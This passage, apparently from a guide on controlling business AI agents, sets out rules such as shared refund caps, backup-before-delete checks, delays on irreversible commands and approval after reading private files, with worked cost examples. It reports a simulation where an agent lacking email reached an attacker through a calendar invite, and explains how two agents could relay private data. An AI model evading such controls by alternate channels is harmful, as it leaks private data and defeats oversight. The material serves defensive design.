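|---|---|---|
| Combination | After the agent reads a private file, its outside messages need approval | Software that records what the agent has read |
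| Total | All agents together may refund at most $1,000 a day without approval | A shared counter at the payment account |
| Order | The agent can't delete a volume until a separate backup has finished | A check with the backup service |
| Speed | Irreversible commands wait 30 minutes so that monitoring can catch up | A queue the agent can't skip |
| Exceptions | Any exception to these rules expires after a month | A dated list that one named person maintains |

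Totals are the easiest to enforce. Suppose refunds under $100 run automatically and a fault makes the agent issue 500 of them overnight. The firm could lose nearly $50,000 without any single refund breaking a rule, while the daily limit would cap the loss at $1,000. The limit has to cover the whole account, because 20 agents with separate limits could still refund $20,000. A weekly total for each supplier would stop the stock-control agent from splitting its orders.

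Limits on combinations can create a lot of work for approvers. The operations agent sends 600 emails a month, and if half of them follow a look-up of customer records, the rule produces 300 approval requests, or about 14 each working day. The firm could exempt emails to the customer whose record the agent has just read, if the agent has read no other customer's record. If nine in ten of those 300 emails qualify, 30 requests a month remain.

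The rule also has to cover every route out of the firm. In the office simulation, an agent that had lost its email tool still reached the attacker through a calendar invitation. Having one agent read private files and another send emails won't help if the two can exchange messages, because the first can pass on what it has read. The software would have to apply the restriction to the second agent as soon as it receives anything from the first.
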